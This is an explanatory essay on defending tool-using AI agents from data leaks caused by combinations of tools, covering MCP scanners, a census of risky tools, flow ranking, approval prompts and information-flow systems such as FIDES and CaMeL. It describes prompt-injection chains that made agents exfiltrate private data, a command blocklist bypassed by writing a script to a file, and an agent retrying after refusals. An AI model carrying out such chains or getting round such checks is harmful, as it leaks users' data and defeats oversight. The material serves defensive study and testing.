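Invariant Labs released a preview of the method in its scanner, MCP-scan, which Snyk has since renamed Agent Scan. The scanner searches a computer for the configuration files of known agents, mostly coding assistants and desktop applications such as Cursor and Claude Desktop. It connects to the MCP servers listed in those files and retrieves their tool descriptions. According to Snyk's *Agent Scan*, the scanner runs some checks locally and sends the tool names and descriptions to Snyk for the rest.

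The scanner has to start a local server to get its descriptions, which means running whatever command is in the configuration file. A reviewer who scans a suspicious server on an ordinary laptop runs it on that laptop, so Snyk recommends using a sandbox for files from untrusted sources.

Snyk Agent Scan's output changed during 2026. According to TypingMind's *Snyk Agent Scan*, a copy of Snyk's documentation, version 0.5 reports issue codes, while version 0.6 reports scored risk indicators for threats such as exposure to untrusted or private data. The documentation mentions toxic flows in its summary of version 0.5 but not of 0.6. The new scores may still take combinations into account, but a reviewer who needs a list of dangerous combinations should check that the current version produces one.

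Neither Invariant Labs' announcement nor Snyk's documentation gives any accuracy figures. *MCP-38* (2026) sorts MCP threats into 38 categories and lists four that MCP-scan covers, but this measures the scanner's breadth, not its accuracy. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) calls the technique promising but "still in its early stages". Without an error rate, a clean scan is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

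This scanner would also detect the shop's tools only if the shop offered them through MCP. *AgentFlow* instead analyses the agent's own program. It looks for cases where text from a prompt can reach the agent, the agent can run a sensitive tool, and the text can end up in that tool's arguments.

### Does a scanner have to check every combination?

If the danger depends only on P, U and O, checking sets of up to three tools is enough. In that case, a security analysis doesn't have to consider every combination of tools, contrary to what Invariant Labs argues.

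The argument is stronger when one tool prepares something that another tool needs. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser server with tools for opening a page, clicking on it and uploading a file. The first two seem to affect only the browser, and the third looks like ordinary file selection. Used in sequence, the three tools sent a file from the user's computer to a website the attacker controlled. The vendor first said the report was out of scope, then patched the upload tool about two weeks later.

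Even sequences like this can be found without searching every combination. Zha and colleagues' software, SCAN-MCP, uses a language model to check, for each ordered pair of tools, whether the first tool's output or side effect could feed the second or make it possible to run. It then joins the accepted pairs into longer chains. *X-AgentRed* (2026) builds attack sequences across several services in much the same way. Fifty tools have 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs, which is manageable. For a server with 22 tools, SCAN-MCP's 462 pair checks cost about 19 cents.

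This shortcut can miss combinations too. SCAN-MCP only reports chains of up to four tools, and 25.8% of those chains have four, so it probably misses longer ones. Following one tool's output into the next can also miss a leak that depends on combining two separate results, such as the wiki page and courier site that together revealed what each customer had bought.

### The MCP-SEC census

Zhao and colleagues, who showed that an attacker can combine tools from several MCP servers, also measured how common the necessary tools are. Their 2025 census covered 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools, taken from two public directories and an open-source list. They called their system MCP-SEC, and it works in five steps:

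1. The software connects to each server and downloads the name, description and input schema of every tool.
2. A language model reads all of a server's tools together and decides which ones can take in outside text, read private data or send text out.
3. People check the model's reasoning against the original descriptions.
4. The software has an agent in Cursor use each labelled tool, and a model reads the chat log to see whether the tool did what its label implies.
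5. People check those results against the logs.

The census used different names for the three capabilities, but they closely match the labels used here:

| Capability | Label | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes in outside content | U | 487 | 128 |
| Reads private data | P | 406 | 155 |
| Sends data out | O | 190 | 96 |
| All three | P, U, O | 2 | 2 |
| At least one | Any | 1,062 (8.7%) | 370 (27.2%) |

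(The paper's detailed breakdown of servers adds up to 368, not 370, which makes no practical difference.)

Of the 1,062 tools, 1,043 had exactly one capability, 17 had two and only two had all three. Someone who installed every tool could fill the three roles in 487 × 406 × 190 ways, or about 37.6 million, and only two of those ways use a single tool. Nobody would install every tool, but reviewing tools individually finds so little because almost all of the danger comes from combining them.

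The capabilities were concentrated in the kinds of server one would expect. About 37% of communication and email servers could send data out, 29% of development and testing servers could read private data, and 28% of social media servers could bring in outside content. A developer who connects one server of each kind could easily give an agent all three capabilities. The risky servers were not all obscure, since 82 of them had at least 100 stars on GitHub.

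The 8.7% is probably an undercount, because a tool that wouldn't run couldn't pass the fourth step, even if it might be dangerous in a company that had set it up properly. About 30% of the servers needed access tokens that were hard to get, for example because signing up required a credit card. Others needed complicated setups or didn't run reliably.

### Testing the chains

Zhao and colleagues then built ten chains from popular tools, each with one tool per role. Nine chains combined tools from different servers at random, and the tenth used three tools from one mail server. They planted instructions in outside content, made a routine request in Cursor and checked whether private data reached the attacker's account. They ran each chain ten times and counted it as successful if the data arrived at least once.

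Nine of the ten chains succeeded at least once in ten runs, and three of those succeeded in six to eight runs. The chain that never worked combined crawling a web page, reading work plans and publishing the names of music collections. The researchers concluded that models are easier to lead through tools with related functions. This is useful for ranking combinations, but unrelated functions are a poor reason to drop one from the list, since an attacker might find a better pretext.

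They also tried one chain on seven models, counting Cursor's automatic model selection as one. Five leaked data at least once. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in most runs, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The best models have become harder to hijack since then, so nine out of ten is not a good estimate for a new agent. The tool counts don't depend on the model in the same way, because they describe what the tools can do.

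The census took 255 hours of automated analysis. People spent another 71 hours checking labels and 143 hours checking test results, which together come to 63 seconds per tool. At that rate, checking the shop's ten tools would take about ten minutes. A minute per tool may be enough to read a description and a log, but not to find out who belongs to a chat channel or which rows a database role can read.

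### What has changed since the census

The census covered only a small part of the ecosystem even in 2025. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) mentions an audit of 67,057 servers in six registries, using data from mid-2025. In May 2026, *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) counted 63,639 separate code repositories linked from three registries. The two counts use different sources and methods, so comparing them doesn't show how fast the ecosystem has grown, but both are far too large to check by hand.

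*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2026) found 18,770 servers in the official registry. Of these, 3,007 had neither a public package nor a link to source code, so an outside reviewer has only the descriptions to work from.

The same researchers examined 177 tools from 20 popular servers and confirmed that 95 (54%) could carry an attacker's text into the agent's context. In the census, only 4% of tools took in outside content. The samples are very different because Zhang and colleagues chose only servers that read from outside sources. They also counted any field that an outsider can write, including the title of a proposed code change or the biography in a user profile. Their definition of U is better for a defender, and a reviewer who uses it should probably expect many more U labels than the census found.

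### How accurate are the newer tools?

SCAN-MCP finds and reads the code behind each tool as well as the tool's description. A language model lists where data enters the code and which sensitive operations that data could reach, citing lines of code as evidence. Ordinary software then keeps only the chains that begin with untrusted input and end in a dangerous operation. Zha and colleagues ran it on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, which produced 27,123 reports, 31% of them about chains of tools.

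Most of those reports are unconfirmed. To estimate how many are right, the researchers took 100 servers and tried to reproduce each reported effect in a sandbox. They also tested versions of SCAN-MCP with parts removed:

| Version | Confirmed, all reports | Confirmed, chains of tools |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 124 of 150 (83%) | 19 of 20 |
| Without the evidence and pattern filters | 168 of 519 (32%) | 27 of 96 |
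| Without extracting each tool's code | 46 of 215 (21%) | None reported |
| The same model reading the raw code alone | 64 of 126 (51%) | 6 of 8 |

In all 19 confirmed chains, running the last tool alone did not produce the effect, so the combination was necessary. Earlier in the process, 96% of the labels for data sources and dangerous operations were correct, as were 98% of the links between tools.

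The filters removed 369 reports, but 44 of those described real problems, including eight chains. A team with little time would want the full system, because most of its reports are worth reading, while a team that wants a complete list might prefer the noisier version. Nobody knows how many real problems the 100 servers contain, so even the noisier version's list can't be shown to be complete.

SCAN-MCP also detects chains only within a single server, so it wouldn't connect the shop's database tool to an email tool from another supplier. The sample of confirmed chains included none from servers with 50 or more tools, although those servers produced 31% of the chain reports in the full collection. The comparison excluded Agent Scan because it examines deployed configurations.

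Tool descriptions may be enough to assign U labels alone. Zhang and colleagues gave a language model only the tools' names, descriptions and input schemas. It flagged 94 of the 95 tools they had confirmed as vulnerable, at an average cost of $1.65 per server. However, it flagged 143 of the 177 tools in total, and flagging every tool would have caught all 95. A simpler method using the same model still found only 81. It tended to label actions such as merging a code change as trusted, and missed the text that outsiders could put in the response.

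*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) reports that software that reads code found 94% of capabilities in Python servers and 96% in JavaScript and TypeScript ones. If a labeller finds each label 94% of the time and its misses are independent, it will list 0.94³, or about 83%, of flows that use three different tools. A single miss can also remove many flows. If the labeller missed the O label on the shop's email tool, the list would lose nine of its 45 flows.

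Some high published scores are for detecting malicious tools or skills, not dangerous combinations. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) reports 97.89% accuracy in telling malicious English-language tool descriptions from harmless ones. In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), simple pattern matching caught 250 of 270 malicious skills, and a rule based on information flow caught no others. Neither result helps the shop much, because none of its ten tools is malicious and all would pass a test for malice.

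### When the description is wrong or incomplete

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19,200 tool descriptions with their code and found that 9.93% didn't match. One example is a weather tool that also saves the city the user asked about and reports the query to an analytics service. If another company runs that service, the tool is an outbound channel, but nothing in the description would lead a reviewer to give it an O.

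Not every mismatch counted in the 9.93% would make a tool lose a label. Most commonly, the description promised more than the code did, which would tend to cause false alarms. Hidden functions and undisclosed data transfers are more serious because they can keep a combination off the list. A mismatch doesn't imply dishonesty, since developers often change code and forget to update the description.

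A tool's description can also be accurate but leave out what the reviewer needs. When another agent started copying customers' notes into the shop's wiki, the wiki search tool's description and code stayed the same, so a scanner that reads only those would have missed the new U. A chat tool's description can't show whether a freelancer has joined the channel. Someone who knows the company has to supply these facts.

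### Shells and other general tools

The two tools in the census with all three capabilities had them because they were very general. One ran commands on the user's computer. A command can download a web page, read a private file or send that file to an outside address, so the tool could fill any role in an attack.

Two such tools out of 12,230 looks low, given that the census included 71 servers for command execution. Some of those servers may have allowed only a few safe commands. Reviewers may also have labelled other tools only by their main purpose, which is an easy mistake when a description just says "runs a command".

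A list of forbidden commands doesn't justify removing a label. Zha and colleagues describe a server where one tool ran commands but blocked dangerous ones, and another wrote files. An attacker could use the second tool to write a forbidden command to a file, then use the first to run that file. The first tool checked only the command it received, not the file's contents.

If the shop gave its agent an unrestricted shell, the shell would be a minimal dangerous set by itself, and the number of flows would rise from 45 to 4 × 4 × 6 = 96. The longer list would be of little use, because even with transfers between the other tools blocked, the shell alone could still read private data and send it out. The shop would have to restrict the shell itself, for example by running it in a sandbox with no private files and no network access.

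### False alarms

When Zhang and colleagues' reviewers read the source code, they rejected 35 (24.5%) of the 143 attack scenarios the software had suggested. The usual reason was that the tool returned only an identifier, a count or a status code, which could not carry an attacker's instructions. Deliberate protection was rare, and 92% of the flagged tools passed on outside content without filtering.

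The wording of a tool's description can also mislead a model. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), which uses a language model to classify threats, acknowledges that it may flag legitimate security-testing tools as malicious because their descriptions sound aggressive. Its precision and recall are unknown.

It makes sense for the software to label tools generously and for a person to remove labels only with evidence from the code or the configuration. A missing label can hide a way for data to leave the database, which is worse than a reviewer spending a few minutes on an unnecessary one. But if nearly every tool got every label, the software would flag almost every agent and people would stop reading the results.

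### Tools that change after approval

A correct label can become wrong when a tool changes. Someone may deliberately replace an approved tool with a malicious one, which security researchers call a rug pull, but ordinary updates can also make a label wrong. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) studied 515 servers and catalogued changes such as new tools, new optional parameters and replaced implementations. If an update to the shop's ticket tool added an optional parameter that let the agent add extra recipients, an attacker would no longer need to have opened the ticket to receive the reply.

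Invariant Labs' scanner warned users when a tool's description had changed. This catches new instructions hidden in the description, but not code changes that leave the description the same. Public registries don't help much either. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions from 8,900 servers and points out that the registry keeps no versions of tool definitions, so its records can't show a change in what a tool does.

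A company can instead test the tool's behaviour. *ProbeID* (2026) describes software that sends a tool the same requests at approval and again later, then compares the answers. Seven tools changed behaviour over the following weeks although their recorded server versions stayed the same, so pinning a version number would not have caught these changes. In an experiment with tools swapped after approval, a gate based on this check reduced corrupted calls from 93 of 1,476 to 20 of 1,159.

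Some tools' answers are supposed to change, so a person has to decide which differences matter. One tool that reported current conditions received the highest possible drift score in every later test. Comparing answers would also miss a tool that still returned the same result but had started sending a copy somewhere else. The shop would have to watch the tool's network traffic or read its new code to catch that.

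## Ranking, breaking and retesting the combinations

The shop ends up with 15 read-send pairs, 11 minimal dangerous sets and 45 flows, whether it uses a spreadsheet or a scanner. It can't deal with all of them at once, and some are much worse than others. One could send every customer's address to a stranger, while another could show a supplier an internal page about parcel sizes.

### Deciding what to fix first

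Five questions are enough to put most combinations in order. These are the answers for four of the shop's pairs:

| Pair | What can the agent reach? | Who could receive it? | How much fits? | Can the shop undo it? | Who decides first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database and email | Every customer's orders and address | Anyone the agent names | Pages of text | No | Nobody |
| Database and status post | Every customer's orders and address | The public | Pages of text | It can delete the post, but not copies | Nobody |
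| Database and ticket reply | Every customer's orders and address | The customer who opened the ticket | Pages of text | No | Nobody |
| Wiki and web fetch | Internal pages | The owner of any website | Thousands of characters per request | No | Nobody |

A reviewer can sort the pairs by the first two questions and use the other three to separate close cases. This puts the database and email pair first among the thefts, because an attacker can name the recipient, and the database and status post pair first among the accidents, because a single careless post reaches everyone. Sorting is simpler than scoring each answer from one to five and multiplying the scores. The multiplied score looks precise but can mislead, because a low score for capacity would push a pair down the list even if it could still carry a password-reset code.

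The shop can undo very few leaks. It can cancel a leaked access token within minutes, but it can't make a customer's leaked purchase history private again.

OpenAI's guide for heads of security offers three measures for comparing whole agents:

- **Reachable surface** covers everything the agent can read, change or contact.
- **Effective blast radius** is the damage it could still do with every control in force.
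- **Maximum completed effect** is the worst thing it can finish before another person or system has to decide.

Suppose staff must approve every email the shop's agent writes. The agent's reachable surface stays the same. It can now only draft emails on its own, but its maximum completed effect is still posting the whole customers table to the public status channel. OpenAI's guide makes the same point about an agent that summarises customer cases. Approval limits the sending, but the agent has already read the records and may have another way to disclose them. The guide therefore recommends limiting both what the agent reads and what it sends.

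Capping rows is one way to limit reading. If the database tool returned at most 50 customers per session, the agent could still have investigated the 38 double charges, and one bad session could expose only 50 people. But an attacker who can start many sessions would get 50 more customers' records each time.

### Three cuts and what they cost

To eliminate every minimal dangerous set, the shop has to remove one of the three labels everywhere. Five tools carry O, and the agent can't do support work without P. U comes from the database's free text, the inbox and web fetch. Removing the email tool only reduces the flows from 45 to 36, because the agent can still send data out in four other ways.

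| Cut, each added to the ones above | Minimal dangerous sets | Flows | Read-send pairs | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 45 | 15 | Nothing |
| Hide free-text columns from the database tool | 7 | 30 | 15 | The agent can't read tickets or delivery notes. |
| Remove web fetch | 4 | 12 | 12 | The agent can't track parcels on couriers' websites. |
| Remove inbox reading | 0 | 0 | 8 | The agent can't read customers' emails. |

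For the first cut, the shop gives the agent a database view with customer numbers, products, dates, amounts and delivery status. The view has to leave out tickets, names and addresses because customers type all three. Ordinary code can fill in the names and addresses when a message goes out. The database is still marked P, since a purchase history is private even when it's listed under a customer number instead of a name, so the number of read-send pairs stays at 15.

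The second cut loses little functionality if a developer replaces web fetch with a small tool that takes a tracking number, checks it with the courier and returns one of a few fixed statuses. This tool would carry a P at most. It would add four read-send pairs but no minimal dangerous sets.

The third cut removes much of the reason for having the agent, because staff would have to read each email and describe the problem themselves. If they pasted the customer's message into the chat to save time, the agent would be reading untrusted text again and the zero would no longer hold.

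Even then, eight read-send pairs remain. Each combines the database or the wiki with the status post, email, ticket reply or calendar invitation. An honest mistake could leak data through any of them. In five of the eight, normal work never requires private data to pass between the tools, so the shop can forbid the transfer outright. The other three, which combine the database with email, ticket replies and calendar invitations, need a check on whose data is going to whom.

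The first two cuts look worth making. The shop could reasonably stop there and concentrate on the 12 remaining flows, which all start with a message in the support mailbox.

### Breaking a combination without removing a tool

Row-level security can further restrict the database view to rows about the customer the agent is currently helping, which leaves a hijacked agent little to steal. Later maintenance can weaken this protection, because a developer may add a column to the view without thinking of the agent.

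The shop can also fix the recipients by having its email tool accept a customer number instead of an address and send the message to the address on file. An attacker could no longer name an outside mailbox, but could still open an account and have other people's data sent there. Fixed recipients therefore work best with limits on which rows the agent can read, so that only the person the data concerns can receive it. Allowlists of websites are a weaker version of this restriction, because listed sites can change owners or forward requests.

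Separate sessions keep the customer's words away from the private data. One session reads the email, extracts an order number and picks a type of request from a fixed list. Ordinary code passes only those two values to a second session, which looks up the order and replies. Requests that fit no type go to staff. The separation fails if the first session can pass on a summary, a saved note or any other free text.

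Filters look for planted instructions in what the agent reads, and some models are trained to ignore such instructions. *AgentDyn* (2026) shows how much the results depend on the test. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of office, travel, banking and chat tasks, and 9.0% of the time on AgentDyn's more changeable tasks. While under attack, the model completed about 80% of its tasks on AgentDojo and 53.4% on AgentDyn. A filter is worth having against casual attempts, but it does nothing about accidents, which involve no planted text. Having a filter isn't enough reason for the shop to take a flow off its list.

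### Human approval and its limits

Asking a person before each risky action is the usual fallback, and Meta's Rule of Two relies on it for agents that need all three properties. But people are unreliable at judging these requests. In an experiment described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who decided case by case approved 96 of the 238 actions in permission prompts that went beyond the task, or about 40%.

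If a member of staff approved 40% of harmful messages, independently each time, three attempts would get at least one through with probability

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78.

Among the first 94 participants, rules they wrote themselves in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval did.

Outside experiments, many people stop reading the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described refusing several requests and then watching the agent try another approach. The study also warns that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue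 or deadlines rather than trust.

Fewer and better approval prompts should help. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could reverse it. Software then blocks the dangerous actions, allows the minor ones and asks a person about the rest. The shop could block status posts that contain customer data, allow replies that contain only the recipient's own order, and ask a person about everything else.

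The approval prompt should name the recipient and the people whose data is in the message. A prompt that reads only "Send email?" gives staff nothing to judge. Showing the agent's earlier actions also helps, because the leak comes from the sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a screen that links earlier actions to the proposed one and shows their combined consequence.

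### Information-flow control: FIDES

Denning's lattice, which blocks data from going where its label forbids, is an early form of information-flow control. Applied to the agent's whole context, it would rule out any public post after a look at the customers table. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a system called FIDES that loosens this restriction. It works in five steps:

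1. Each tool result gets two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it.
2. Anything derived from several inputs gets the strictest combination of their labels. It is untrusted if any input was, and its readers are the people who may read every input.
3. If a result would make the labels on the agent's context stricter, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use that name in later tool calls without seeing the contents.
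4. When the model needs something from hidden text, it can ask a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The software can restrict the answer to yes or no, which leaves very little room for an attacker's instruction.
5. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels. One rule allows a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced it. Another allows data to go out only if every recipient is on its list of readers.

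Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One is from Priya and contains early sales figures, and another is from Marco, who isn't cleared to see them. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the readers

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the software won't let it reply to Marco without asking.

On the shop's status channel, FIDES could keep the 38 customer rows in a variable while the model wrote a general apology. If the model tried to add the rows, the second rule would block the post because the public isn't on the rows' list of permitted readers.

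This depends on the shop always enforcing the second rule, the one about readers. Microsoft's sample policy for chat messages allows a message that satisfies either rule, on the reasoning that a disclosure must be intentional if no attacker influenced it. The double-charge post started with a manager's honest request, so this policy would have allowed the leak if the shop had labelled the order rows as trusted. Tools in read-send pairs should have to satisfy the rule about readers no matter who made the request.

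In Costa and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o. FIDES without its final checks still let 21 through. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent, so the main difference was in how much ordinary work each could finish:

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
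| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of these failures are deliberate, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which is what an attacker wants it to do. Others happened because GPT-4o confused variable names, and a better model helped. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

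FIDES prevents direct copying of labelled data, but an attacker who can see which tools the agent calls, or when, might still infer something about the data.

Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), FIDES treats any tool without a label as trusted and public, so a forgotten label removes the protection without warning. Setting up FIDES therefore also starts with the shop's labelled table. For tools from many suppliers, *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) puts the checks in a gateway that intercepts every MCP call.

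*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to reduce how often an agent has to ask a person for approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action finished 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without needing any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for its successor, PRUDENTIA. PRUDENTIA tells the model about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them.

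It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data once. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email instead of approving ten separate actions. However, a user who skims the email may also endorse an instruction planted in it. Kolluri and colleagues don't offer this option for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

### CaMeL and its successors

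CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and writes a short Python program for the whole task.
2. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, a quarantined model without tools extracts it.
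4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies that tool's policy and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose a shop employee asks the agent to answer the latest email about a delayed parcel. The program fetches the email, extracts an order number, looks up the order and replies to the sender. An instruction planted in the email can't add a step that emails out the customers table. It could make the quarantined model return someone else's order number, but the policy would block the reply because the sender isn't allowed to read that order.

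Reports vary widely on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. In a rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. In Nikolaou and colleagues' comparison, which used Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed 49. The runs used different models and adaptations of the software, so the shop would have to measure the effect on its own tasks.

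Most of the protection for data comes from the policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model with the policies switched off. With the policies on, every attack failed, but the agent again completed far fewer tasks.

Planning everything in advance gets harder as the work becomes less predictable. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for operating a desktop computer averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo.

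Using CaMeL in every agent also doesn't guarantee that the group is protected. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected a database agent and a notification agent through a coordinator. They planted an instruction in the database and asked the system to post a summary of job applicants to Slack. The database agent and the coordinator treated the planted text as data. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which read the whole request as trusted instructions and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

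The multi-CaMeL extension passes instructions and data between agents separately. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the extension. The attacks were weak by current standards, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them unaided. The tests also ran without data policies, so although they show that attackers couldn't change the plan, they don't show that private data was safe within it.

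On a second benchmark, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the task completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The extension lowered those two models' rates by less than one further point. This kind of protection seems to reduce task completion less as models improve.

Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks the entire plan before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as "after a database query, never post to the status channel". It could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 tool policies this way. It leaves rules about who may read what to CaMeL's run-time checks, because those permissions may not exist until the agent fetches the data. *SPA* (2026) extends information-flow control to agents that continue from one request to the next, and points out that systems with a separate policy for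 each tool are only as good as the policies people write.

### Can a fixed list foresee every combination?

Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, argue that fixed, global policies can't prevent leaks that depend on context. In their example, a developer asks an agent to copy a configuration file into a new project and later publish the project on GitHub. If the file only contains display settings, both steps are fine. If it contains a private access key, the second step leaks the key, as they observed with Claude Haiku 4.5. A fixed rule must allow both cases or block both, and users soon switch off rules that block ordinary work.

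They propose choosing a policy for each call. Software first analyses a tool's code to find out whether it can write files or use the network. When the agent calls the tool, small sandboxes inside it enforce the policy for that situation. In the configuration example, a sandbox could hide the file with the key and let the agent publish everything else.

The researchers tested their prototype on three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. It made the right decision in all six cases, while a sandbox with one fixed policy was right in three. The test was small, and the researchers supplied the correct policies themselves, which is easier than working them out automatically. The prototype also works only with tools written in Rust.

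Their argument is right about fixed rules, but a list of combinations only has to show that one tool can read private files and another can publish them, not predict which file will contain a key. A reviewer would have marked the file reader P and the publishing tool O, which would have put the pair on the list before anyone copied a file.

The list then shows where run-time checks belong. Seven of the read-send pairs never need to carry private data, so a fixed rule is enough for them. Only the other eight need a check on the actual data and recipient. Without the list, the shop would have to check every call or guess which ones need it.

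### Testing the list

The shop should test its controls in a copy of the system that contains no real customer data. It first plants marker records, which are invented entries that exist nowhere else. Each data source gets its own markers, so a tester who finds one outside the system knows which source it came from. A marker customer should have an unusual name, purchase and total, because the agent may reword one detail and keep another. The outbound channels should lead to places the shop controls, including a test mailbox and a website whose logs it can read.

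Two tests check different things about each flow on the list. In the first, a short script replaces the model and requests the read, then the send. If the marker arrives, no control outside the model stopped it, so the shop is relying on the model's judgement. The script does the same thing every time, so one run per flow is usually enough.

The second test uses the real model. A tester puts a harmless instruction in the untrusted source, makes a routine request and looks for the marker at the receiving end. Twenty runs for each of 45 flows come to 900 runs, but by the rule of three, 20 clean runs on a flow only put its failure rate below about 15%. Longer series are best saved for the highest-ranked flows. The read-send pairs need a separate series with ordinary requests and no planted text.

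OpenAI also recommends rehearsing the response to an attempted transfer of sensitive data. Staff should practise stopping the agent and cancelling its credentials as two separate steps, because a token may still work after the task ends.

Different changes call for different tests:

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A tool is new or has an update | Label it, recalculate the lists and test every flow that includes it. |
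| The agent's database role gains a permission, or the database gains an extension | Check whether queries can now write or reach the network. |
| A table or column is new | Check who writes it and what it reveals, then test the flows that use the database. |
| A channel has a new recipient | Check whether that person may see everything the agent could send there. |
| The agent runs on a new model | Repeat the tests with the real model. The lists stay the same. |

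The extra work is often small. A new tool that can only send adds three read-send pairs and nine flows to the original lists. A tool that returns private data and customers' text adds five pairs and 35 flows, so it deserves a longer review before anyone connects it.

Some changes happen outside the company and don't trigger a retest, such as a trusted domain expiring or a supplier altering a tool without changing its version number. The shop should therefore also repeat the scripted tests on a fixed schedule, perhaps weekly, since they need no model and take only minutes.
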